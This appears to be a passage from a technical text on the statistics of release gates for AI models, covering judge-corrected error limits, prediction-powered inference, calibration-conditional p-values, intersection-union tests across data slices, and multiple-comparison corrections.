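Feng and colleagues state their error limit "conditioned on" the human-labelled set, but their proof gives a weaker guarantee than one for the particular set a team has collected. They define the set as the prompts, answers and human marks, without the judge's verdicts on those answers. The proof fixes the human marks, and therefore the counts $n_1$ and $n_0$. It then averages over both the large judge-labelled sample and the judge's verdicts on the human-labelled answers, which are used to estimate the TPR and FPR.

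The proof does not treat even the answers as fixed. It models the number of flagged failures as binomial, with $n_1$ trials and the judge's long-run TPR as the success probability. That is correct for freshly drawn failures, but for 40 particular failures, some obvious and some subtle, the average chance of a flag can differ from the long-run rate. If the judge always returns the same verdict on the same text, fixing the texts also fixes the estimates, leaving no randomness to average over. The argument therefore supports a guarantee that is conditional on the two counts and averaged over the answers that could make up the set. An appendix to the same work describes the guarantee as holding in expectation over both datasets, which fits this reading.

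The difference is large in the worked example. Suppose the judge's true rates of flagging are 90% for failures and 5% for acceptable answers, and the model's failure rate is exactly at the 25% limit. The judge then flags 26.25% of the model's answers in the long run. With the human-labelled set above, the threshold is 23.3% and the team practically never certifies the model. In another set of the same size, the judge might flag 38 of 40 failures and 13 of 160 acceptable answers. The threshold would then be 26.7%, and the team would certify the model 86% of the time. By the normal approximation, the false-release rate exceeds 5% for about one human-labelled set in ten and 50% for about one in twenty. The average over all sets is still about 5%.

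Feng and colleagues show this happening with real labels. A small classifier mislabelled 41% of the tweets in a hate-speech dataset, and the limit was 30%. In one set of 25 human-labelled tweets, the judge wrongly objected to nine of the classifier's 17 correct labels. The estimated limit on the judged rate rose to 67%, the observed rate of 44.7% looked safe, and the test certified the classifier. In another set of 25, the same judge objected to none of 22 correct labels. (They picked these sets to illustrate disagreements between methods, so they don't show how often this happens.)

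The second set also shows a weakness in the formula. If the judge makes no mistakes on the human-labelled answers, both estimated variances are zero and the allowance for calibration error disappears, although 22 answers without a mistake can't rule out an FPR of 10%. According to the abstract, the method controls the Type I error in finite samples, but the theorem allows the error to exceed 5% by an amount that shrinks like one over the square root of each sample size, with an unstated constant. For 40 failures, one over the square root is 0.16. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the normal approximation may be poor for very small sets or rare failures, and suggest exact binomial bounds for those cases.

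### When the judge is worth using

For large samples, Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which the corrected test has more power than a test on the human labels alone:

$$(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2 > \frac{1}{r(1-r)}\left[\frac{r_0^2\,\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{r} + \frac{(1-r_0)^2\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{1-r}\right].$$

With a limit of 25%, a true failure rate of 20% and a TPR of 90%, the judge helps only if its FPR is below about 11%. This requirement is much harder to meet when failures are rare. With a limit of 5%, a true failure rate of 2% and the same TPR, the FPR must be below about half a percent. This is because nearly all answers are acceptable, so even a small uncertainty about how often the judge flags them is large compared with the 2% failure rate. Safety evaluations often look for rare failures, so this is probably the most important restriction on the method.

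The experiments agree with the condition. In simulations with 100 human labels, 10,000 verdicts and a limit of 25%, Feng and colleagues fixed the TPR at 95% and raised the FPR. At an FPR of 5%, the corrected test missed far fewer good models than the human-only test. At 50%, it did no better and sometimes did worse. They also tested two small toxicity classifiers on public comments and tweets, and the safety of answers from the model Alpaca-7B, with judges of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The corrected test did better than the human-only test when the judge was accurate and worse when it was not. The rate of false certifications stayed within 5% throughout, but each of the 1,000 trials drew a new human-labelled set. The experiments therefore test the average rate over such sets, not the rate for any one set.

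Prediction-powered inference, a family of methods for combining a few trusted labels with many machine predictions, usually did better than the corrected test. It starts from the failure rate in the human labels, $\hat r_M$, and adjusts it:

$$\hat r = \hat r_M + \lambda\,(\hat\jmath - \hat\jmath_M),$$

where $\hat\jmath$ is the judged rate in the large sample and $\hat\jmath_M$ the judged rate in the human-labelled one. If the judge flags more answers in the large sample, the small one was probably a little too easy, and the estimate goes up. The original version sets $\lambda = 1$. PPI++ chooses the $\lambda$ that minimises the estimated variance, and a third version, ridge PPI, adds a penalty to stabilise that choice. With $\lambda = 0$ the method ignores the judge.

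Each method's own formula, applied to the worked example, gives the following thresholds.

| Method | Certifies if the estimated failure rate is below |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 20.0% |
| Corrected threshold | 21.5% |
| Prediction-powered, $\lambda = 1$ | 22.1% |
| PPI++ ($\lambda = 0.78$) | 22.3% |
| Corrected threshold, judge's rates known exactly | 24.1% |

The corrected test uses the human labels only to measure the judge and doesn't use the fact that 40 of the 200 answers failed. The prediction-powered methods use both pieces of information, which helps most when the judge is poor. In the experiments, none of these methods beat the version of the corrected test with known rates. Feng and colleagues defend their method as a diagnostic tool because it shows a team which kind of error its judge makes and whether a better judge or more labels would help.

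Lee and colleagues give a stronger reason to prefer the correction. Unlike the prediction-powered estimate with $\lambda = 1$, their estimate, which inverts the same relation, stays unbiased when the human-labelled set and the test set contain different proportions of failures, provided the judge's two error rates are the same in both. A team that needs more failures to measure the TPR can therefore seek them out. Whether a judge's error rates stay the same from one candidate model to the next is a separate problem. On Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot answers, no judge that Lee and colleagues evaluated was accurate enough to beat a human-only evaluation with the same labelling budget, although stronger judges came closer.

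A team can also build known bounds on the judge's accuracy into the test, for instance that the TPR is at least 80%. Feng and colleagues found that such bounds increased power, especially with fewer than 50 human labels. If the judge is worse than the bound, the error guarantee no longer holds. The team should also choose its judge on data separate from the calibration labels, since picking the one that looks best on those labels makes the estimates too favourable.

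### A guarantee for the set actually drawn

The difference between the error rate averaged over calibration sets and the rate for one set is easiest to measure when the calibration set is used only to set a cut-off. In a larger version of their memorisation test, Cooper and colleagues score 5,000 control passages and use the fifth-highest score as the cut-off. A passage that was never in the training data scores above it with probability 5/5001, or about 0.1%, averaged over draws of the controls. A release team could set a judge's cut-off the same way, by scoring 5,000 answers that people have rejected and accepting a new answer only if it scores above the fifth-highest of them.

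The rate for a given set of controls follows a known distribution. Replace each control's score by the share of the whole control population that scores higher. If the controls are independent draws and scores don't tie, these shares are uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. The true false-positive rate is the fifth-smallest of 5,000 such numbers, which has a Beta(5, 4996) distribution. The binomial calculation from the earlier test with 99 controls and a 5% target gives the chance that it exceeds a value $t$:

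$$\Pr(\text{rate} > t) = \sum_{i=0}^{4}\binom{5000}{i}\,t^i(1-t)^{5000-i}.$$

| True false-positive rate | Share of control samples that exceed it |
|---|---|
| 0.10% | 44% |
| 0.15% | 13% |
| 0.20% | 3% |

In both tests the cut-off is the fifth-highest score, and the standard deviation of the true rate is a little under half its average. Using fifty times as many controls lowered the rate by a factor of fifty but did not improve its relative precision, because that depends on how many controls lie beyond the cut-off.

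A team that wants a guarantee for its own control set can use one that holds with probability $1-\delta$ over draws of the set. With $\delta = 5\%$ and 5,000 controls, it has three options. It can tighten the cut-off to the second-highest control score. The true rate then exceeds 0.1% for only 4% of control sets, but the average rate falls to 0.04% and the test detects less. It can keep the cut-off at the fifth-highest score and claim only that the rate is at most 0.18%. Or it can collect more controls. With 50,000, a cut-off at the 39th-highest score is strict enough, and the average rate is 0.078%, much closer to the 0.1% target.

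The 0.18% figure is a Clopper–Pearson bound, the standard exact bound for a binomial rate. After $x$ events in $n$ independent trials, the upper bound $U$ at error $\delta$ solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{x}\binom{n}{i}U^i(1-U)^{n-i} = \delta.$$

Any rate above $U$ would produce $x$ or fewer events with probability below $\delta$. Similarly, any rate below the lower bound would produce $x$ or more events with probability below $\delta$. These bounds don't rely on a normal approximation, and the interval between them doesn't shrink to zero width when no events are observed. For the judge that made no false flags on 22 correct labels, the 95% upper bound on its FPR is 12.7%.

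The same bounds turn the judge-based test into one with a guarantee for the human-labelled set actually drawn. A false release happens when the estimated limit on the judged rate is too high, so the team needs lower bounds on both the TPR and the FPR. With 2.5% error for each, 36 flags out of 40 give a TPR of at least 76.3%, and eight out of 160 give an FPR of at least 2.2%. The limit on the judged rate becomes

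$$0.25 \times 0.763 + 0.75 \times 0.022 \approx 20.7\%,$$

and after the allowance for chance in the 10,000 verdicts the threshold is 20.1%. For at least 95% of human-labelled sets, a team that follows this rule falsely certifies a model at most 5% of the time, given the set it has.

The conditional version lowers the threshold from 23.3% to 20.1%. Most of the drop comes from the exact bounds, which assume that both rates are at their worst together. A version based on the normal approximation, which subtracts a separate allowance for each dataset, gives 22.6%. A threshold of 20.1% corresponds to a corrected failure rate of 17.7%, which is stricter than the 20% that a test on the human labels alone would require. For a single decision, the team would do better to test on the human labels directly. The conditional version makes more sense for a team that will reuse one labelled set for many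 models and can't afford new labels for each.

Unlike the strict conditional guarantee defined earlier, a "with probability $1-\delta$" guarantee also doesn't imply an unconditional guarantee at the same level. The error rate can be as high as 100% for the share $\delta$ of calibration sets where the guarantee fails, so the unconditional limit is only $\alpha + \delta$, or 10% in this example. A team that needs 5% overall must divide that 5% between $\alpha$ and $\delta$, for instance by setting each to 2.5%.

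### Many tests on one calibration set

When a team reuses a calibration set, its errors also tend to occur together. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) study this in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, where the calibration set contains ordinary examples and the null hypothesis for each new example is that it comes from the same population. Their p-value is the rank-based one from the memorisation test. If the calibration scores happen to be less extreme than usual, every new example looks more unusual than it should, and all the p-values are too small. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates this with two draws of the calibration set, one of which shifts the p-values down and the other up.

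Suppose we test each of 1,000 ordinary examples at the 5% level, using 99 controls per test. On average 50 fail, whether or not the tests share their controls. The standard deviation of the number of failures is about 7 if each test has its own controls and about 23 if all the tests share one set.

Bates and colleagues show that any two p-values for ordinary examples have a correlation of $1/(n+2)$, where $n$ is the size of the calibration set. This correlation is tiny for one pair, but its effect accumulates in methods that add up evidence across many p-values. Fisher's combination test, for instance, checks whether a batch contains any outliers by summing $-2\log p$ over the batch and comparing the total with its distribution for independent p-values. If the batch is three times as large as a large calibration set, a nominal 5% test gives a false alarm 20.5% of the time. For the worst tenth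 of calibration sets, the rate is at least 71.7%. Correcting the critical value brings the average false alarm rate back to 5%.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the usual way to control the FDR, still works when the p-values share a calibration set. It sorts the $m$ p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $k\alpha/m$, and rejects the $k$ nulls with the smallest p-values. The FDR stays at or below $\alpha$ under a kind of positive dependence in which a larger p-value for one true null makes larger values for the others more likely. Bates and colleagues prove that p-values sharing a calibration set have this property. The guarantee averages over calibration sets as well as new examples, so a company that has bought one expensive reference set could have an average share of false discoveries above $\alpha$ for as long as it uses that set.

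To cover that company, Bates and colleagues construct calibration-conditional p-values, which satisfy

$$\Pr\Big[\Pr(p \le t \mid \text{calibration set}) \le t \ \text{ for all } t\Big] \ge 1-\delta$$

for an ordinary example. The outer probability is over draws of the calibration set. An ordinary p-value of $i/(n+1)$ is the average, over calibration sets, of the true false-positive rate at the $i$-th most extreme calibration score. The method replaces this average with an upper bound $b_i$, and chooses the bounds so that all $n$ of them hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$. The exact binomial calculation does this for a single cut-off fixed in advance. Covering every cut-off at once requires somewhat larger bounds.

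With 1,000 calibration examples and $\delta = 10\%$, the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. The increase in the smallest p-value matters most when there are many tests. Under a Bonferroni correction at 5%, an example more extreme than all 1,000 calibration scores can lead to a rejection among up to 50 tests with ordinary p-values, but only up to ten with adjusted ones. These figures use bounds that Bates and colleagues designed to limit the increase in small p-values. The bounds are more conservative than necessary for a single test, where a nominal 5% level behaves like 3.75% or less with large calibration sets. Bates and colleagues recommend a version tuned by simulation, which loses little power for either one test or many when the calibration set is large.

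Given the calibration set, the tests are independent because each new example is drawn separately. A team can therefore apply any procedure designed for independent p-values to the adjusted ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then controls the FDR for the team's own calibration set, unless that set is among the fraction $\delta$ for which the bounds fail. This fraction does not grow with the number of tests. Because the bounds hold at all cut-offs simultaneously, the team can also look at the calibration scores before choosing a cut-off.

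## A gate that requires no loss on any slice

A model's overall failure rate can fall while the model gets worse for some of its users. Zhang and colleagues construct an example with eight slices, which could be languages. In it, an update raises the average score by 11.5 percentage points but lowers the score on one slice by 6 points. A team that tolerates a loss of at most 1 point on any slice should not release this update, so its gate has to compare the update with the current model on each slice.

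Let $D_s$ be the candidate's true average score on slice $s$ minus the incumbent's, and let $\varepsilon_s$ be the largest loss the team tolerates on that slice. A false release is the release of a candidate with $D_s < -\varepsilon_s$ on at least one slice. Both models answer the same examples, and $\hat D_s$ is the average observed difference between their scores on slice $s$. If an automated judge gives the scores, then $D_s$ is a difference in judged quality, and the judge's errors need separate treatment.

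### Finding no harm and ruling it out

Take a single slice, and suppose $\hat D$ varies normally around $D$ with standard error $\sigma$. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three rules:

- Point estimate: release if $\hat D \ge -\varepsilon$.
- No detected harm: release if $\hat D + 1.645\,\sigma \ge -\varepsilon$.
- Non-inferiority: release if $\hat D - 1.645\,\sigma \ge -\varepsilon$.

The no-detected-harm rule limits false blocks, and the non-inferiority rule limits false releases. These rules correspond to the two null hypotheses compared earlier.

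In their example, the true change is $-0.20$, the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10, so the candidate's true loss is four times the tolerance. The no-detected-harm rule still releases it with probability 0.558, compared with 0.00083 for the non-inferiority rule. The same calculation with other standard errors gives the following release probabilities.

| Standard error | Point estimate | No detected harm | Non-inferiority |
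|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1% | 8.8% | under 0.001% |
| 0.10 | 6.7% | 55.8% | 0.08% |
| 0.20 | 22.7% | 81.5% | 0.8% |

Testing on a quarter of the examples doubles the standard error. Under the no-detected-harm rule, a team can therefore make a bad candidate easier to release by testing it on fewer examples. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), the US drug regulator's guidance on trials that measure several outcomes, warns that a failure to reject a null hypothesis may only mean that the sample was too small.

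When data are scarce, the non-inferiority rule has the opposite problem, in that it rejects most acceptable candidates. With a standard error of 0.10, a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent passes only 13% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 25 times as many examples.

Some current gates use the point estimate. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a training system that releases a new version of a small language model only if, among other checks, its accuracy on every earlier test suite has dropped by no more than 5 points. The gate uses an exact paired test to check for improvement, but its check for losses makes no allowance for chance. In simulations with 20 to 200 test items, *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) found that a point-estimate rule with a 3-point tolerance released 29% to 42% of candidates that had got worse. The Bayesian gate it proposes released 22% to 35% of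 them. That gate treats the two models' results as independent, so it gains nothing from running them on the same items.

Small observed gains are the least reliable. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, studied updates to conventional prediction models, many of them clinical, under a rule that accepts any update with a positive observed gain. When tested on data reserved from the start, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates were no better than the old model. Among those with an observed gain of half a point or less, the share was 38% to 64%. These failure rates are partly due to choosing each update as the best of many on the same data used to decide whether to accept it.

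### Why each slice can use the full 5%

With 32 slices there are 32 tests, and a Bonferroni correction would seem to require running each at $5\%/32$. A gate that requires every slice to pass doesn't need it. For each slice, the null hypothesis is that the loss reaches the tolerance, $D_s \le -\varepsilon_s$. Let $p_s$ be a valid p-value for that null. The gate releases the candidate only if

$$\max_s\, p_s \le \alpha.$$

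Suppose the candidate is unsafe. Then at least one slice has a loss beyond the tolerance. Pick one such slice and call it $s^*$. A release requires every slice to pass, including $s^*$, so

$$\Pr(\text{release}) \le \Pr(p_{s^*} \le \alpha) \le \alpha.$$

The team doesn't need to know which slice is $s^*$, and the slices can depend on each other in any way. Bonferroni adds up the probabilities of several events when any one of them would cause an error. Here an error requires passing the test on $s^*$, and the other tests can only make that error less likely.

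Statisticians call this an intersection–union test. The null hypothesis is a union because a failure on any slice makes it true, and the gate rejects it only when every slice's test rejects its own null hypothesis. *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980) proposed the test for buyers inspecting goods. Its example was upholstery fabric, which had to meet nine standards for properties such as strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. Some measurements were continuous, some were counts, and many were probably correlated, so a realistic joint model would have been very hard to write down. With this test, the buyer needs only a valid test for each property.

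To keep the overall error rate within 5%, each slice has to be tested at the full 5% level, even though a candidate exactly at the tolerance on two independent slices then passes both tests only 0.25% of the time. Testing each slice at about 22% would raise that to 5%, but a candidate at the tolerance on one slice and excellent on the other would then pass about 22% of the time. Berger proved that this second kind of candidate is the worst case, because the error rate of the full-level test reaches exactly $\alpha$ when one property just misses its standard and the others are practically certain to pass. The FDA likewise rejects proposals to test each outcome at 6% or 7% when a drug has to succeed on both.

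Berger also used an older result by Erich Lehmann to show that, under certain conditions, no other test has more power among those in which a better result on one property never turns acceptance into rejection. Outside that class, *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities* (Liu and Berger, 1993) constructs a more powerful test for normal data. It has the same error limit as the likelihood ratio test, which in that setting amounts to requiring a pass on every slice at the full level. The extra power is hard to use in a release gate, because a worse score on some slice could then turn a candidate's rejection into acceptance.

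### How the rules behave with many slices

Zhang and colleagues simulated the gate with 1, 8 and 32 slices. On each example, the candidate scores either 0.2 above or 0.2 below the incumbent. One slice has a true loss of 0.022, just over the tolerance of 0.02, while all the others gain 0.08. With 512 examples per slice, the exact non-inferiority test passes a slice if the candidate is ahead on at least 250. The table shows how often each rule released this harmful candidate in 20,000 trials.

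| Rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No detected harm | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Exact non-inferiority, each slice at 5% | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact non-inferiority, 5% divided among slices | 2.9% | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| Non-inferiority by Hoeffding's bound, each slice at 5% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The no-detected-harm rule gets worse as slices are added because it divides its 5% among them. This correctly limits false blocks, but the rule then needs stronger evidence of harm on a slice to stop a release. With 32 slices, it blocks the release only if the candidate is ahead on 196 or fewer examples in some slice.

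The harmful loss in this simulation exceeds the tolerance by only 0.002, much less than the standard error of about 0.009, so no test could have reliably detected it. Larger losses are easier to detect, but by a normal approximation, the no-detected-harm rule with 32 slices would still miss a loss of 0.05 on one slice about a third of the time.

A second set of trials used a safe candidate that gained 0.01 on every slice. The entries below are the rates at which the exact test released it.

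| Examples per slice | Slices | Each slice at 5% | 5% divided among slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| 128 | 8 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 512 | 8 | 69.4% | 15.7% |
| 512 | 32 | 23.9% | 0.0% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100.0% | 99.7% |

Testing each slice at the full significance level avoids a correction for the number of tests, but a good candidate still has to pass every test. With 512 examples, it passes one slice about 96% of the time but passes all 32 independent slices 24% of the time. Drug trials have the same problem on a smaller scale. The FDA calculates that a trial with 80% power on each of two independent outcomes has 64% power to succeed on both, and it advises sponsors to think carefully before requiring success on more than two.

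Lowering the standard of evidence doesn't solve this. Even under the point-estimate rule, a candidate whose true margin is one standard error on each of 32 independent slices would pass them all only 0.4% of the time.

The loss of power depends on how independent the slices are. Zhang and colleagues repeated the 32-slice study with randomness shared across slices, as might happen if a team translated the same questions into 32 languages. When the slices shared all their randomness, the safe candidate's release rate rose from 24% to 96%. The harmful candidate's release rate stayed just under 3%.

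More data also restores the power. Zhang and colleagues show that a candidate with a margin $\gamma_s = D_s + \varepsilon_s$ on each of $K$ slices passes with probability at least $1-\beta$ if each slice has

$$n_s \ge \frac{W_s^2}{2\gamma_s^2}\left(\sqrt{\log\frac1\alpha} + \sqrt{\log\frac K\beta}\right)^2$$

examples, where $W_s$ is the width of the range in which score differences can fall. This is for a gate that uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average from its range alone. For 80% power at the 5% level, going from 1 slice to 32 raises the requirement per slice by about three quarters. The total number of examples rises about 56-fold, because each slice needs its own.

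### When the correction is still necessary

The argument applies to one decision that depends on all slices together, and doesn't show that 32 separate confidence bounds are all correct. If a team publishes a 95% lower bound for each of 32 independent slices, the chance that at least one is too high can reach $1 - 0.95^{32}$, or 81%. To claim with 95% confidence that all the bounds hold, the team needs a correction, such as computing each bound at an error rate of $5\%/32$.

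A team also needs a correction if it acts on slices separately, for example by releasing the candidate in the languages that passed and keeping the incumbent in the others. A false release can then occur in any language regardless of the results in the others, so the union bound applies again.

Baghi (2026), in *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition*, works with a case like this. A diagnostic system can pay for more inputs, such as further heart-monitor leads, before it answers. Baghi groups cases by the inputs the system ended up with, and the system answers only in the groups it has certified. On benchmark tasks with a 10% error limit, calibrating on all groups pooled together left one group with 14.5% errors. Certifying each group separately brought the worst group down to 3.4%. The system then answered 35.0% of cases, or 30.5% when the limit had to hold for all groups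 at once. (An error in these benchmarks is a disagreement with what the model would have answered given every input.)

### Choosing among several candidates

The intersection–union argument also assumes a single candidate. If a team tests several and releases whichever passes, each unsafe candidate adds another chance of a false release. In the earlier simulation of 100 harmful candidates, each had a true loss of 0.0205 against a tolerance of 0.02 and was tested on 2,048 examples. Any one candidate passed about 3.6% of the time, within the 5% limit, but without a correction at least one of the 100 nearly always passed.

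*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a general method for such searches. Its original purpose was to choose settings of a trained model, such as the confidence below which an image classifier declines to answer. For release decisions, the method has three steps.

1. Fix a list of $J$ candidates before looking at the certification data. For each, the null hypothesis is that it violates the requirement.
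2. Compute a valid p-value for each candidate on the certification data. All the candidates can use the same examples.
3. Certify a set of candidates with any procedure that keeps the familywise error rate (FWER) at or below $\alpha$. Release any member of the set, or keep the incumbent if the set is empty.

The proof is short. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the procedure makes no false rejection, so the certified set contains no unsafe candidate. Whatever the team then picks from the set is safe. It can choose the certified candidate with the highest score on the same certification data without weakening the guarantee. (That score will still tend to be flattering, a problem taken up under testing a model after choosing it as the best.)

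When a candidate must pass on every slice, its p-value is the largest of its slice p-values, and the multiple-testing correction covers only the number of candidates. With ten candidates, 32 slices and an overall level of 5%, each slice test uses a 0.5% significance level. Correcting for all 320 tests would lower that to 0.016%.

A team that can guess in advance which candidates are safest may avoid the correction. In fixed-order testing, the team ranks the candidates before certification, tests them in that order, each at the full level $\alpha$, and stops at the first failure. Suppose the candidates are blends of the incumbent's and the updated model's weights, from 10% updated to 100%. The team would probably start with the 10% blend, which is closest to the incumbent.

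To see why this controls the error, let $j^*$ be the first unsafe candidate in the order. Every other unsafe candidate comes later, and testing gets that far only if $j^*$ passes. Certifying any unsafe candidate therefore requires passing $j^*$, so

$$\text{FWER} \le \Pr(p_{j^*} \le \alpha) \le \alpha.$$

Angelopoulos and colleagues write the first relation as an equality, which holds only if the safe candidates before $j^*$ are certain to pass. The proof works for any order chosen without the certification data, and it doesn't require the blends to get steadily worse as the share of the update grows. But a bad order reduces power, because the team can't test anything after an early failure.

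In a simulation with 1,000 possible settings and 5,000 examples, fixed-order testing found acceptable settings at a risk limit of 15%, while the Bonferroni correction found none. Both methods found some at 20%, and neither did at 10%. If good candidates could be anywhere in the list, a team can start testing at several points and divide $\alpha$ among them.

Other methods fall between these two. A team with two candidates can test each at 2.5% and, if one passes, test the other at 5%. If both are unsafe, a false certification requires at least one to pass at 2.5%, which happens at most 5% of the time. If only one is unsafe, its chance of passing is at most 5%, because it is never tested at a higher level. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a general version, sequential graphical testing, in which the error budget of each candidate that passes is redistributed to others according to weights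 fixed in advance.

The simplest option in Zhang and colleagues' protocol is to search on development data, freeze one candidate and test it once at the full level. They tried this on the eight-slice example from the start of this section, which had a tolerance of 1 point. If one number controls how much of the update to blend in, the tolerance permits a sixth of the update, for an average gain of 1.9 points. If the two halves of the model can be blended by separate amounts, the best safe blend gains 6.7 points. With 2,048 examples per slice for the search and the same number for certification, the two-number search achieved an average gain of 4.8 points, against 1.3 for an equally large search over one number. Neither search released a harmful model in any of its 4,000 trials. Zhang and colleagues built the example to favour the two-number search, and they say it gives no evidence that real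 networks behave this way.

### What the guarantee averages over

Zhang and colleagues' unconditional guarantee comes from averaging a limit on the probability of a false release that holds for any given development data. These data determine which candidate the team brings to the gate. A false release is possible only if that candidate is unsafe, and the gate then releases it with probability at most $\alpha$. The argument requires certification data independent of everything the team used to build the candidate. It also requires independent examples within each slice, so several questions about one document count as a cluster.

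The argument also depends on keeping the incumbent when a candidate fails. Doing so can never count as a false release, because the incumbent's difference from itself is exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues insist on keeping the exact model file because a retrained copy would be a new candidate with an unknown true difference. Keeping the incumbent is safe only in this relative sense, since an incumbent that already serves one language badly will continue to do so.

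The 5% limit doesn't apply to the share of released models that are harmful. In the simulation with 100 harmful candidates, the corrected gate made a false release in 3.0% of trials, but because every candidate was harmful, so was every model it released. Zhang and colleagues also warn against reading the 5% as the probability that a particular released model is unsafe. That probability depends on how often the team's candidates are unsafe, which the test doesn't use.

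### How much data the gate needs

Zhang and colleagues also ran the whole procedure on a real public dataset of 1,797 small images of handwritten digits. Each digit was a slice with a tolerance of 3 points. They trained a small network, then continued training it on only the digits 0 to 4, which reduced its overall accuracy from 94.8% to 73.0%. Blends of the two versions reached about 94.9%, but the gate rejected the proposed blend in all five runs. In a second study, the extra training covered all ten digits and raised accuracy to 95.9%. The proposed blends were also more accurate than the incumbent on average, but the gate rejected those too.

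The reason was the number of images. Certification had only 35 to 37 per digit, and the gate used Hoeffding's bound. For a pass/fail score the difference can be anywhere from $-1$ to 1, so the allowance for chance with 36 images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log 20}{36}} \approx 0.408.$$

To pass, a candidate had to beat the incumbent by about 38 points on every digit, so an exact copy of the incumbent would have failed. No candidate can improve that much when the incumbent is already right more than 90% of the time.

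Zhang and colleagues calculate that the allowance falls below 3 points at about 6,658 examples per slice. A candidate as good as the incumbent would then pass one slice about half the time or slightly more. By their formula, about 30,600 examples per digit are enough for an 80% chance of passing all ten.

That number is large mostly because Hoeffding's bound uses only the range of the differences and ignores how rarely the two models disagree. If the models are equally good and disagree on 5% of images, a normal approximation gives a requirement of about 740 images per digit for the same 80% chance. Zhang and colleagues accept that paired tests might do better but caution that a normal approximation is not a finite-sample guarantee.

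Even so, 36 images are too few for a better test to certify a candidate that merely matches the incumbent. A candidate that truly loses 3% of images and gains none would match the incumbent on all 36 with probability $0.97^{36}$, or 33%, so no valid 5% test can release a candidate just because it matched on all 36. The candidate would have to match on at least 99 images, with no losses, to bring this probability below 5%.

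*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) reduces the number of labels needed by using the fact behind McNemar's test, that only examples on which two models disagree affect the difference $D$ between their scores. If the models disagree on a share $\rho$ of inputs and each score is between 0 and 1, then $|D| \le \rho$. A team can measure $\rho$ without labels, and if it is reliably below the tolerance, the candidate passes. Otherwise, people need to label only a sample of the disagreements. In a test on 785 pairs of models, this method certified 56% of harmless updates without labels. When it needed labels, the median was 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling inputs at random.

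Sunaryono's method, BRIDGE, is designed to avoid reserving data for certification. It divides the existing labelled data into three parts, chooses an update using two and tests it on the third, and rotates through the parts. It accepts the update only if a lower bound on the pooled gain exceeds a set margin. On 11 new datasets, 1.1% of the updates BRIDGE accepted were no better than the old model, compared with 19.1% under the any-gain rule. But after acceptance, BRIDGE chooses the update again using all three parts, so the final choice is not tested on held-out data. Its statistical bound covers the average over many tasks, which is weaker than a limit on false releases for each task.

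Balachandran's guarantee is closer to what a release gate needs, but it requires the score to depend only on the model's answer and the correct label, as it does for classification and exact-match questions. Open-ended answers graded by a judge don't meet this requirement. Two models seldom write the same text, so nearly every example would count as a disagreement.

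## Comparing several models at once

The gates described so far compare each candidate with a single incumbent. But a team often has several models that answered the same questions and wants to know which ones differ. Four models make six pairs. If all four were equally good and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one false claim at the 5% level would be $1 - 0.95^6$, or about 26%. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions, and uncorrected tests produced at least one false claim in 19.2% of 2,000 repetitions.

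The tests are dependent because the pairs share models. If model A is lucky on these questions, it looks too good against B, C and D all at once. Let $X_A$ be A's average score, and suppose that each model's average has variance $v$ and any two averages have covariance $c$. Then

$$\operatorname{Corr}(X_A - X_B,\; X_A - X_C) = \frac{v-c}{2(v-c)} = \frac12.$$

The covariance from shared questions cancels out of the correlation between two differences that have a model in common. This correlation is $-\tfrac12$ if the shared model comes first in one difference and second in the other. If all the differences have the same standard error, at least one pair of models differs significantly if and only if the highest- and lowest-scoring models do. Under a normal approximation, the chance of at least one significant difference at the 5% level is 20.3% for four equally good models, in line with the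 simulation. For six models, which form 15 pairs, it is 37%, compared with 54% for 15 independent tests.

### Four procedures on the same p-values

Suppose the six comparisons give the p-values below. The other columns show the threshold each procedure applies at the 5% level.

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0034 |
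| 0.011 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 | 0.0068 |
| 0.014 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 | 0.0102 |
| 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 | 0.0136 |
| 0.040 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 | 0.0170 |
| 0.200 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0204 |
| Nulls rejected | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with $5\%/6$ and rejects one null. Sture Holm's 1979 procedure starts with the same threshold for the smallest p-value. If it rejects that null, it compares the next smallest p-value with $5\%/5$, the one after that with $5\%/4$, and so on, and it stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Here it stops at the second step, because 0.011 is above 0.010.

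Holm's procedure limits the familywise error rate (FWER) under any dependence between the tests. Suppose $m_0$ of the nulls are true. When the procedure first rejects a true null, it has already rejected at most all the false ones, so its threshold is at most $\alpha/m_0$. A false rejection therefore requires at least one of the $m_0$ true nulls to have a p-value of $\alpha/m_0$ or less. By the union bound, this has probability at most $m_0 \cdot \alpha/m_0 = \alpha$. Holm's procedure rejects everything Bonferroni does and sometimes more, so a team that only needs tests has no reason to prefer Bonferroni.

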